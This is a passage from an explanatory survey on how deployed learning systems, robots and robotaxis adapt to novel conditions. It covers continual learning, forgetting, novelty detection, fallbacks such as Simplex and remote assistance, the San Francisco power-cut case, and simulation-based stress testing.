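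In *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues tested a similar system, Coltrane, on Monopoly games whose rules changed without warning. Some changes are easy to detect. A single roll of 8 shows that a die doesn't have the usual six faces. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because any one roll could have come from a fair die. If the loaded die lands on 1 half the time and on each other face 10% of the time, it takes about 24 rolls on average before the results are a thousand times more likely with that die than with a fair one.

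A system can detect a change without identifying exactly what changed. If a property suddenly costs twice as much, its rents may have doubled too, or the change may affect every property of the same colour. Coltrane keeps several hypotheses, updates their probabilities as the game goes on, and chooses moves by simulating possible continuations. It tries small changes to its model first, on the assumption that most of the old rules still hold.

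In tournaments of 20 to 50 games, Coltrane's performance dropped when the change arrived and typically recovered in less than one game. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Coltrane*, report that it regained its earlier performance, and sometimes exceeded it, in a formal external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. A rule change can improve performance by creating an opportunity, such as cheaper mortgages. The results are encouraging for worlds that someone can write as a program, but they are weaker evidence that diagnosis is what makes an agent adapt, since agents in the wider SAIL-ON programme that could characterise a novelty did not adapt significantly better.

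Sometimes repairing the model is not enough because the robot lacks a skill it needs. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, combine model repair with practice. If a robot cannot reach a table because a door is now shut, it marks the action as unreliable and explores until it finds that the door must be open. It then adds this condition to its model and learns the necessary movements by reinforcement learning. In simulation, their system learned faster than earlier ones. They say that such hybrid systems often need millions of interactions to adapt to even minor changes, which would put a lot of wear on a real robot arm.

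### Should a deployed system ever stop learning?

Most systems still learn almost everything before release. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and that human experts do the learning for them by collecting data and building new versions. This fairly describes the weights of most models, but it leaves out in-context learning.

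Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. The environment is too complex for the agent. No policy that it can represent, or find with the data and computing power available, is the best one for everything it will meet.
2. The environment and the goals keep changing. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions change, people revise what they want, and new situations arise.
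3. The agent still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release.
4. An agent that keeps learning from this signal will do better than one that stops.
5. Therefore the best agent never stops learning.

The first premise is plausible for a household robot but false for checkers, which Behdin and colleagues note a program has provably solved. But the premise does not imply that the weights must change. The walking robot coped with many surfaces by changing only its estimate. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning could in principle count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and work out which of its earlier actions caused a result.

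The second premise supports the argument only if the reward changes along with the goals. If a delivery company decides to prioritise keeping pavements clear but still rewards its robots for speed, further learning will make them better at the old goal.

Behdin and colleagues use the third premise to limit their claim. They call a setting with a reliable reward "measurable deployment" and concede that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal. A home robot also gets much less feedback than one in a factory full of instruments.

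The fourth premise depends on the learning method, and the evidence offered for it comes mainly from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and updates its model every one and a half to two hours. After learning from users' responses, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from the results of its matches, and the company credits the system with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

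Both systems make huge numbers of decisions, get feedback quickly and lose little from a single mistake. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas testing a new way to merge on a lorry in traffic could endanger other drivers. The rewards are also imperfect, since a programmer may accept code that contains a bug.

Cursor's case also has features of both adaptation and retraining. The changes are based on evidence from use, but each one is a new model that the company releases. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly to relying on people to decide when and how it happens. For safety, whether anyone can check a change before it takes effect matters more than whether it counts as adaptation or retraining.

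They answer the objection that a tested, fixed policy is safer by arguing that such a policy can become unsafe as the world changes. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails while a continual learner keeps working. They recommend monitoring a learning system all the time and keeping a fallback policy ready. This is sensible, but the monitoring needs a measure of success that does not depend on the same sensors as the learning. If a dirty camera makes a robot's mopping look perfect, the reward will be high and the monitor will detect no problem.

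### What a system can lose by learning

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is loss of certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one set of weights. If a safety review takes two weeks and the model changes every two hours, the finished review describes a version that is 168 updates old. The paper proposes a way for a language model to update its weights without changing the compressed file that its developer released. An identical file makes record-keeping easier, but it does not show that the updated model still behaves like the one that passed the tests. A later section discusses how regulators approve systems that change after release.

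Learning something new can also make a network worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is especially worrying for rare conditions. A car that learns only from its recent trips may get better at driving on dry roads and worse at driving in snow over a dry summer, and its summer results would not show the decline.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on new text, most of the forgetting was in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in that text. Whenever a token is absent, training makes it slightly less likely. These small pushes all go in the same direction, and a common training algorithm rescales them into full-sized steps. A small change to that algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable test settings, without hurting the new learning. Repairing the same weights after training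 recovered less than 5%.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) protects another part of the network. A weight matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of separate directions,

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where a larger $\sigma_i$ means that the direction has a stronger effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples changes mainly the strongest directions. Methods in which a model learns from its own outputs, such as reinforcement learning, mostly leave them alone and cause less forgetting. The paper's method freezes the strongest directions and allows changes only in the weakest. Even with up to 99% of the directions frozen, models still learned the new task well, and the largest ones forgot almost nothing.

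The two papers locate the damage in different places and may not be describing the same kind of forgetting. One studied new training text that leaves out much of the vocabulary, and the other studied fine-tuning for new skills. The effect of model size is also unsettled. *CLaaS* (2026), which trains models on feedback from use and replays earlier experiences to limit forgetting, cites evidence that larger models forget more. A protective method could still work best on large models, but this evidence means that size alone does not prevent forgetting.

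A model can also retain a fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the Qwen3 family twenty facts, one after another. Varied examples helped the models use a fact in unseen questions more than strict repetition did. Sometimes a model could no longer use an earlier fact but still gave the right answer a higher probability than it had before learning the fact, so its weights still contained a trace of it. Twenty facts are very few compared with what a model would need to learn over years of use, so this work is an early step towards a model that can safely keep learning in a job.

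### When adaptation comes too late

A coding agent can try an unfamiliar command to learn what it does, but some changes cannot be undone. Suppose the command would save one minute on every later job but has a 1% chance of destroying data that would take 10,000 minutes to rebuild. Trying it is worthwhile on average only if there are more than about 100 later jobs. If nobody can rebuild the data, perhaps no number of jobs would justify the risk. Restoring the agent's original weights, as RDumb does, will not bring the data back. Behdin and colleagues warn that average reward over a long period can be misleading in such settings, because an irreversible failure affects everything that comes after it.

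A system cannot adapt to a change if it gets no feedback about it. In the example from the section on novelty, the detergent slowly ruined the varnish without causing any change that the robot's camera could detect. More generally, if two environments give the same observations whatever the system does, it will learn the same things in both, so it can succeed in both only if some behaviour is acceptable in both. The same limit was derived for a single picture in the section on robustness. A better sensor, or an owner who complains about the floor, would remove the limit by making the observations different.

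Adaptation is hardest when the first mistake is fatal. The walking robot needs half a second of movement to estimate the ground, and a car at 65 mph travels about 15 metres in that time. If 10% of first encounters with black ice end in a crash before the car has adapted, nothing it learns afterwards can raise its success rate on first encounters above 90%. Developers can use data from the crash to improve other cars, but that is retraining, which does not help the passengers in the car that crashed.

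Learning from experience can even make this case worse. Behdin and colleagues note that an agent may come to treat a rare disaster as impossible. After 10,000 safe trips on a mountain road, a car could learn to take the bends faster, although a run of that many safe trips would be quite likely even if one trip in 10,000 met ice. A safer car would test its grip by braking gently on an empty straight before the bend, as the delivery robot tried a small turn before it reached the kerb. The car can do this only if something makes it suspect ice before it reaches the bend.

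## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, means noticing signs of unfamiliar conditions, such as ice before a bend. A detector computes a score for how unfamiliar the current conditions are and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system can then switch to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour for when it cannot be trusted to operate normally. However, the detector can miss the unfamiliar conditions, and the same conditions that make a fallback necessary can also cause it to fail.

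### Scoring a single picture

Suppose a camera in a nature reserve photographs passing animals and a classifier names them. For each species $k$, the classifier computes a raw score $\ell_k$, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest detector uses the highest probability, the classifier's confidence:

$$\text{confidence}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

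The probabilities have to add up to one, so confidence shows only how far the best species is ahead of the others. With three species, a picture with logits of 9, 4 and 4 gets a confidence of 98.7%. A picture with logits of 3, −2 and −2 gets the same confidence, although it matches none of the species well. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting pictures with low confidence helped "somewhat" with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images, artificial pictures that a network confidently misclassifies.

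The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

The first picture has an energy of about −9 and the second about −3. Higher energy means a less familiar picture, so this score separates the two.

A detector can also ignore the classifier's answer and measure distance. Let $h(x)$ be the features of a picture, the list of numbers that the network computes before it names anything. The distance to the nearest training picture $x_i$ is

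$$D(x)=\min_i\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|$$

This resembles the definition of novelty by Boult and colleagues, except that training determines which differences count. If the network has learned to ignore the ground under the animals, a flooded plain will not increase the distance much.

### Why new things can look familiar

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) builds on Dietterich and Guyer's finding that logits measure familiarity. A detector that uses logits responds when familiar features are missing, but hardly at all when new ones are present. An unknown antelope gets low logits because it lacks the stripes and manes the network detects. But a zebra with a wire snare round its leg still has all its stripes, so the detector will probably treat it as an ordinary zebra. It may also flag a healthy zebra as novel because a bush hides half of its body.

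In autumn 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came up behind police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Slow vehicles ahead are common, and perhaps nothing in the car's sensor data looked new.

Some errors are unavoidable even for a perfect detector. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar pictures, $Q$ the distribution of new ones, and $A$ the set of pictures that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is $P(A)$ and the miss rate is $1-Q(A)$. Whatever set the designers choose,

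$$P(A)+\big(1-Q(A)\big)\;\ge\;1-\max_B\big[Q(B)-P(B)\big]$$

The maximum on the right is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pictures $B$. If it is only 60 percentage points, because many of the new pictures look just like old ones, the two error rates add up to at least 40%.

Designers who did not foresee the new condition have a harder task, because they must choose $A$, the set of pictures the detector accepts, without any pictures from $Q$, the distribution under the new condition. A useful detector must accept some pictures it has never seen, or it would reject every new photograph of a zebra. But a new condition could produce only pictures that the detector accepts, and the detector would miss that condition every time. So no useful detector trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to detect every new condition. A guarantee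 requires an assumption about $Q$, such as that new animals lie far from the known ones in feature space.

Different kinds of novelty also need different scores. Suppose a network has learned to recognise zebras and wildebeest from pictures that each contained only one of the two species, and is then shown a picture with one of each. Its logits for (zebra, wildebeest) are (10, 2) for the first animal and (2, 10) for the second. Taking the highest logit for each animal and then averaging gives 10, the same score as a picture of two zebras with logits of (10, 2) each. Averaging each species' logits over the two animals and then taking the highest gives 6 for the mixed picture but still 10 for the two zebras, so only this second method detects the new combination.

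Tematelewo's thesis uses both calculations in a system for Novel-SS, a benchmark made from 163,560 camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. The benchmark has five kinds of novelty: new species, new activities, new combinations of familiar species, new combinations of familiar activities, and new imaging conditions such as night or fog. Each trial contains at most one kind, but the system is not told which. Another score, based on the density of training pictures in an early layer of the network, is meant to detect changes in light and weather.

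The system detected some kinds of novelty much better than others. One measure is the chance that it gives a novel picture a higher novelty score than an ordinary one, which would be 50% by guessing. This was 100% for night pictures, 96% for combinations of species, 83% for new species, 71% for new activities and 56% for fog. To decide when to raise an alarm, the system compared the scores of the latest 40 pictures with those of the first 300. It raised a false alarm in the one trial without novelty, and never raised an alarm for combinations of familiar activities, such as one animal standing while another moves.

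Detecting a new species did little to help the system recognise it. After an alarm, the system could request labels for up to half the pictures and retrain on them. Its score for identifying new species, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.05 for a version that never looked for novelty. A stronger image model might learn more from the same labels, but this one would have been more useful if it had passed the unfamiliar pictures to an ecologist.

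### Surprise that builds up over time

A single odd reading may mean nothing, while many mildly odd ones in a row can be strong evidence of a change. Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, used this idea in a system called OTACON. It works in homes where motion, door, light and temperature sensors feed a classifier that infers whether the resident is cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. OTACON first fits a probability model $\hat A$ to ordinary sensor data and then computes how surprising each new reading $x_t$ is:

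$$s_t=-\ln p(x_t\mid\hat A)$$

A reading with a probability of one in ten has a surprise of 2.3, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. A one-off event, such as a resident getting up at 3 a.m. for a glass of water, will cause a few high values, so OTACON uses change-point detection to look for a lasting shift in the values and estimate when it began. It then retrains the classifier on data from after that point, unless the change is a nuisance novelty that has not reduced accuracy.

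The researchers ran 90 trials of 200 days for each kind of change, and introduced the change on a random day between the 30th and 50th. The table compares OTACON with an older method that checks each feature of the sensor data separately. "Caught" means the first alarm came after the change, and the delay is an average over those trials only.

| Change in the home | OTACON: caught | Delay | False alarm first | Older method: caught | Delay | False alarm first |
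|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 91% | 0.9 days | 9% | 87% | 16.2 days | 14% |
| Resident pretends to go out, to please a carer | 87% | 18.7 days | 0% | 28% | 1.9 days | 72% |
| Cold sets off motion sensors at random | 57% | 36.5 days | 11% | 90% | 29.7 days | 9% |

The older method's delay was only 1.9 days, but it had already raised a false alarm in 72% of those trials. It did better than OTACON on the cold house, perhaps because it raised an alarm only after most features had shifted, and cold affects all the motion sensors together. Even these results came after the researchers adjusted the older method's settings. Before that, it raised false alarms in almost every trial.

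### When the world does not respond as predicted

The HYDRA framework used gaps between prediction and result to repair its model, and such gaps can also serve as an alarm. If $\hat o_{t+1}$ is what a system expects its sensors to read after an action and $o_{t+1}$ is what they do read, the gap is

$$g_t=\|o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\|$$

If a car slows down much less than predicted when it brakes, that is evidence of ice, even if the road looks dry and no training picture contained ice.

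Whatever the score, designers have to choose how much evidence to wait for. Suppose a delivery robot checks once a second whether its wheels have slipped more than predicted. On normal pavement the check is positive 5% of the time, and on ice 60% of the time. The robot raises an alarm after $k$ positive checks in a row. If each check is positive with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of checks before an alarm is

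$$\frac{p^{-k}-1}{1-p}$$

The table gives the results for a robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second. The last column is for a fleet of 100 such robots, each working ten hours a day on normal pavement.

| Positive checks needed | Average delay on ice | Distance travelled on ice | False alarms per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 seconds | 2.5 m | 180,000 |
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 7 m | 8,600 |
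| 3 | 9 seconds | 14 m | 430 |
| 4 | 17 seconds | 25 m | 21 |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 44 m | 1 |

Each extra check divides the false alarms by about 20 and nearly doubles the delay. If every alarm goes to staff, the company can probably tolerate 21 a day. At that setting, its robots will travel 25 metres on ice before they react, which is too far if there is a kerb in the way. A better sensor would reduce both the false alarms and the delay. It is also optimistic to assume that the checks are independent, since one cobbled street could produce many positive checks in a row.

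Tematelewo measured the same trade-off on weather stations, with simulated blockages of their rain gauges. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so the software predicts each gauge's rainfall from its neighbours and compares the prediction with the reading. For pairs of neighbouring gauges blocked together in a Kenyan network, one method took 81 days on average to detect the fault when up to 20% false alarms were acceptable, and 137 days when the limit was 10%. No setting reduced false alarms to 5% without missing too many faults. Some delay is inevitable, because a blocked gauge gives the right reading until it rains. Larger groups are harder still for many methods, because if a dust storm blocks all the gauges in a district, each one agrees with its neighbours.

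### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response is to **abstain**, or give no answer. Suppose a wrong label costs the ecologists 50 times as much as having someone look at the picture. The classifier should abstain whenever its probability of error is above 1 in 50, or 2%. This rule assumes that the classifier's estimate of that probability is accurate for unfamiliar pictures too. The animal with logits of 3, −2 and −2 would get a label, because its estimated chance of error is only 1.3%. Abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is true when labelling camera-trap pictures but not when driving a car in the middle lane.

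**Asking a person** works only if somebody is free, the connection works, the person can see enough to judge and the situation can wait. The system also has to recognise that it needs help, which language-model agents in *AM-Bench* rarely did. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject the advice it gets. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The car's ability to reject advice is a safeguard against human error, but it may be unreliable. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reported that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

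A third possibility is to hand over to **a simpler controller that engineers have verified**. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple one stands by. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can provably keep the system safe. A monitor uses a model $f$ to predict where the complex controller's next action $u^{\text{complex}}$ would lead from the current state $s$:

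$$u=\begin{cases}u^{\text{complex}} & \text{if } f(s,u^{\text{complex}})\in R\\ u^{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A monitor that checks only where an action leads is especially useful in unforeseen conditions, because it does not need to detect that anything is new. It can therefore work even when the learned controller is opaque and is wrong for reasons that nobody understands.

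The proof still depends on the model. Suppose the simple controller brakes in a straight line, and its designers assumed a dry road, where a car at 65 mph needs about 85 metres to stop. The monitor lets the learned controller drive as long as there is a little more clear road than that. On ice, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², stopping takes about 435 metres, so the monitor hands control to the simple controller far too late. Designers could assume ice everywhere, but then the car would drive very slowly even on dry roads.

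The last resort is **a safe stop**. The car industry calls the result a minimal risk condition, and the legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says the standard definition should set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith argues that a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as able to manage without a driver. A stop is safe only if there is somewhere suitable to stop and other road users can get past. The Coco robot that broke down on a level crossing stopped in an unsuitable place.

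### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen dark signals and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

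In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

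Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic, not dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 Waymo cars were in the area. It also reports at least 63 cases where someone had to retrieve a car manually, which fits the remaining 4%.

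The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they caused. According to the same authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

A precaution that works well in normal times can bring a fleet to a standstill. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together, the staff can answer 40 requests a minute.

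If each car requests help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute. On average, only seven of the staff are busy, and cars rarely wait.

When the lights go out, each car needs confirmation after every five minutes of driving. At first the 800 cars send 160 requests a minute, four times as many as the staff can answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 600 cars are waiting and the 200 still moving send 40 requests a minute. At 40 answers a minute, each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and then waits for 15.

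The jam also builds up fast, with nearly 380 cars waiting after five minutes. To avoid this, the company would need about 80 staff, or the cars would have to request help less than a quarter as often. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real figures. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff step in.

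The example leaves out several things that make matters worse. Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in the right order. People were also competing for help. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car stopped at a busy, dark junction a minute from his destination. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home.

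### A fallback makes assumptions too

The power cut broke an assumption behind the fallback, that only a few cars would need help at the same time. This assumption is reasonable when cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch, but not when one cause affects them all. Waymo's filing calls the situation "a novel challenge", although neither dark signals nor requests for help were new to the designers. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Smith considers such conditions unusual but foreseeable, which seems right for a city with earthquakes.

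The evidence of the problem was in the rate of requests to remote staff across the fleet. A detector inside a single car could not easily have caught it, because each car met only a dark signal, which it could handle. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is a form of change-point detection. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

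This should shorten the queue, but it relies on new assumptions. The message has to reach the cars, and Smith notes that a power cut could also take down the wireless networks. The cars must also cope with whatever else happens at a dark junction, such as police directing traffic by hand, as they did at some junctions during the December power cut. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. That fault may be unrelated to the new instructions for power cuts, but a car that no longer requests confirmation before it crosses has to interpret those signals correctly by itself.

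Other fallbacks have also failed because they depended on conditions that didn't hold. Waiting in traffic works only if the car has enough charge. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars got stuck in the crowds after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Stopping in front of a flooded street works only if traffic can get round the car. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused jams this way during a storm in November. Waymo then paused its service in the city, a fallback for the whole fleet. It has also withdrawn from freeways again, after 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Withdrawal works well for freeways, whose locations are known and fixed, but a company can't withdraw in advance from a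 flood or a power cut it doesn't expect.

Designers can look for such weaknesses by asking whether the condition that triggers a fallback could also disable it, and what would happen if every unit used it at once. For example, a car that has waited a minute for an answer could turn into a side street and park. This would work without staff or a phone signal, but the car would need a free parking space. If 600 cars looked for one in the same few streets, many would block the road again.

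## Searching simulated conditions for failures

Waymo might have discovered the queue for remote staff before the San Francisco power cut by simulating 800 cars at junctions without power, but somebody would first have had to think of cutting power to a whole district. Developers can rely less on such ideas if a program chooses the test conditions. They still have to supply something, such as a rule for how two of the system's answers should relate, a list of factors to vary or a measure of danger, and this limits which failures the tests can reveal.

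### Comparing two answers

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a program's answers to two inputs, so testers do not need to know the right answer to either. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still test a program that calculates sines, because $\sin(0.7)$ must equal $\sin(\pi-0.7)$. For a pedestrian detector $f$, let $T$ be a program that adds light snow to a picture $x$. Light snow leaves every pedestrian in place, so the two answers should match:

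$$f(T(x))=f(x)$$

Suppose the developers run this test on 10,000 unlabelled pictures from their cars, and the answers differ for 600 of them. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so the detector made at least 600 errors in 20,000 answers, an error rate of at least 3%. Because nobody has to label the pictures, the developers can use recordings of odd scenes that they would never have thought to list.

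The 3% is only a minimum, because a detector that overlooks a person in a wheelchair both with and without snow gives the same answer twice and passes the test. The relation may also be false. Heavy snow can hide a pedestrian completely, and mirroring an image of a street also moves the oncoming traffic to the other side, so a car may be right to do more than mirror its steering. A weaker relation is often safer, such as that adding a pedestrian at the kerb should not make the car drive faster.

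### Covering pairs and triples of conditions

Suppose developers describe a drive by ten factors, such as rain, light and type of road, and give each factor four values. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. But many failures may depend on the values of only two factors, such as heavy rain and a low sun. Developers can find those failures by including every pair of values from different factors in at least one test. There are 45 pairs of factors with 16 combinations each, which makes 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them, so a small set of tests can cover them all.

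| What the tests must cover | Number of combinations | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of every factor | 40 | 4 |
| Every pair of values | 720 | about 30 |
| Every triple of values | 7,680 | about 150 |
| Every combination of all ten factors | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The figures of 30 and 150 are roughly what standard software for this purpose achieves.

Thirty such tests will expose any failure that two of the listed values always cause together. They are much less likely to expose a failure that needs four particular values, because any four factors have 256 combinations and 30 tests can include at most 30 of them. The tests also miss a failure that occurs only at a value between two of the chosen ones, or one that depends on an eleventh factor.

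*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews 159 papers on generating driving scenarios. Methods that systematically combine factors dealt with all parts of a scene, including road layout, signs, roadworks and weather. Methods based on recorded data or on optimisation concentrated on other road users. Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that no existing technique produced scenarios that met the requirements of ISO 21448. They also pointed out that the standard provides no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world.

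### Searching for the smallest margin

A test that reports only "crash" or "no crash" gives little guidance about what to try next, because a thousand safe runs all look the same. Testers can instead measure how close each run came to failure. Let $d_t(x)$ be the time to collision at moment $t$ of run $x$, meaning how long it would take the car to hit something if everyone kept moving as they were. The margin of safety for the run is the smallest value it reaches:

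$$m(x)=\min_t d_t(x)$$

An optimisation program then looks for conditions that minimise $m(x)$. If thicker fog cuts the margin from four seconds to three, the program tries even thicker fog. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failure refutes the claim that the system is always safe.

The results depend on how testers measure the margin by which a run avoids failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) measured time to collision from the centre of the car. Two cars that scrape sides have centres closer together than two that collide end to end, so the study's most dangerous runs included many sideswipes. A margin also cannot guide the search towards failures that have no near misses, such as driving through emergency tape.

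Falsification often finds crashes that nobody could prevent, such as one where an oncoming car swerves across the line at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the *likeliest* path to failure. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and let $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ be its probability in the current state $s_t$. The task is

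$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

A second program learns by trial and error to choose the disturbances. At each step it scores $\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)$, which penalizes less likely disturbances more. It gets a bonus if the run ends in failure and otherwise loses points according to how far the run was from failing.

Suppose one simulated crash needs a swerve with a probability of one in a billion. Another needs a pedestrian who steps out, a van that brakes and a patch of oil, each with a probability of one in a hundred. The disturbances in the first crash score $\ln 10^{-9}\approx-20.7$ and those in the second score $3\ln 10^{-2}\approx-13.8$. Both runs get the bonus for failing, so the second has the higher total, and the program learns to produce that crash, which is a thousand times more likely.

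Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. Direct sampling, which draws disturbances at random with their usual probabilities, found none in the same computing time. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had given its advice but before a pilot had reacted. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb, and the system gave all three the same advice. The developers already knew about this rare fault and were working on it.

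The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the search for finding disturbances that made one fail but not the other. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 that led to a near collision only with the new system. A second search, for failures of the old system, found 22. A robotaxi company could check its weekly software updates the same way, looking for situations that last week's version handled better.

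A search that finds nothing does not prove that the system is safe. In the other 82 encounters between two aircraft, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed one that was possible. The simulated pilots also always obeyed the system's advice after a short delay, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a pilot ignoring that advice.

The search treats the system as a black box, so it works equally well whether people wrote the rules or a network learned them. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used it on software that predicts an aircraft's route. It found more failures, and more probable ones, than the methods they compared it to. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems.

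*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an adaptive search for language models, in which earlier results determine the next question. One part of the search looks for new topics, and another searches near what it has already found. The method then groups wrong answers into recurring kinds of failure. It needs a reliable way to check answers, and checking open-ended work is harder than detecting a collision.

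### Estimating rare failures

A list of failures does not show how often they will happen. The simplest way to estimate that is direct sampling, in which testers run the simulator with realistic conditions and count the failures. If each run fails with a small probability $p$, the number of runs needed for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ is about

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%, this is 100 million runs.

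Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the realistic probability of run $x$, and $Q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. Testers draw $n$ runs from $Q$ and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i\text{ ends in failure}\}$$

Each failure counts for less the more the testers have exaggerated its probability.

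Suppose a robotaxi crashes only if another car cuts in sharply and the driver behind is distracted. Each of these happens independently in one run in a thousand, so the true crash rate is one in a million. The testers alter the simulator so that each happens in half of the runs, and a quarter of all runs then end in a crash. The weight of each crash is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{1000}\times\tfrac{1}{1000}}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=\frac{4}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

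About 75 of 300 runs should end in a crash, which gives an estimated crash probability of $75\times 0.000004/300$, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million runs to match it.

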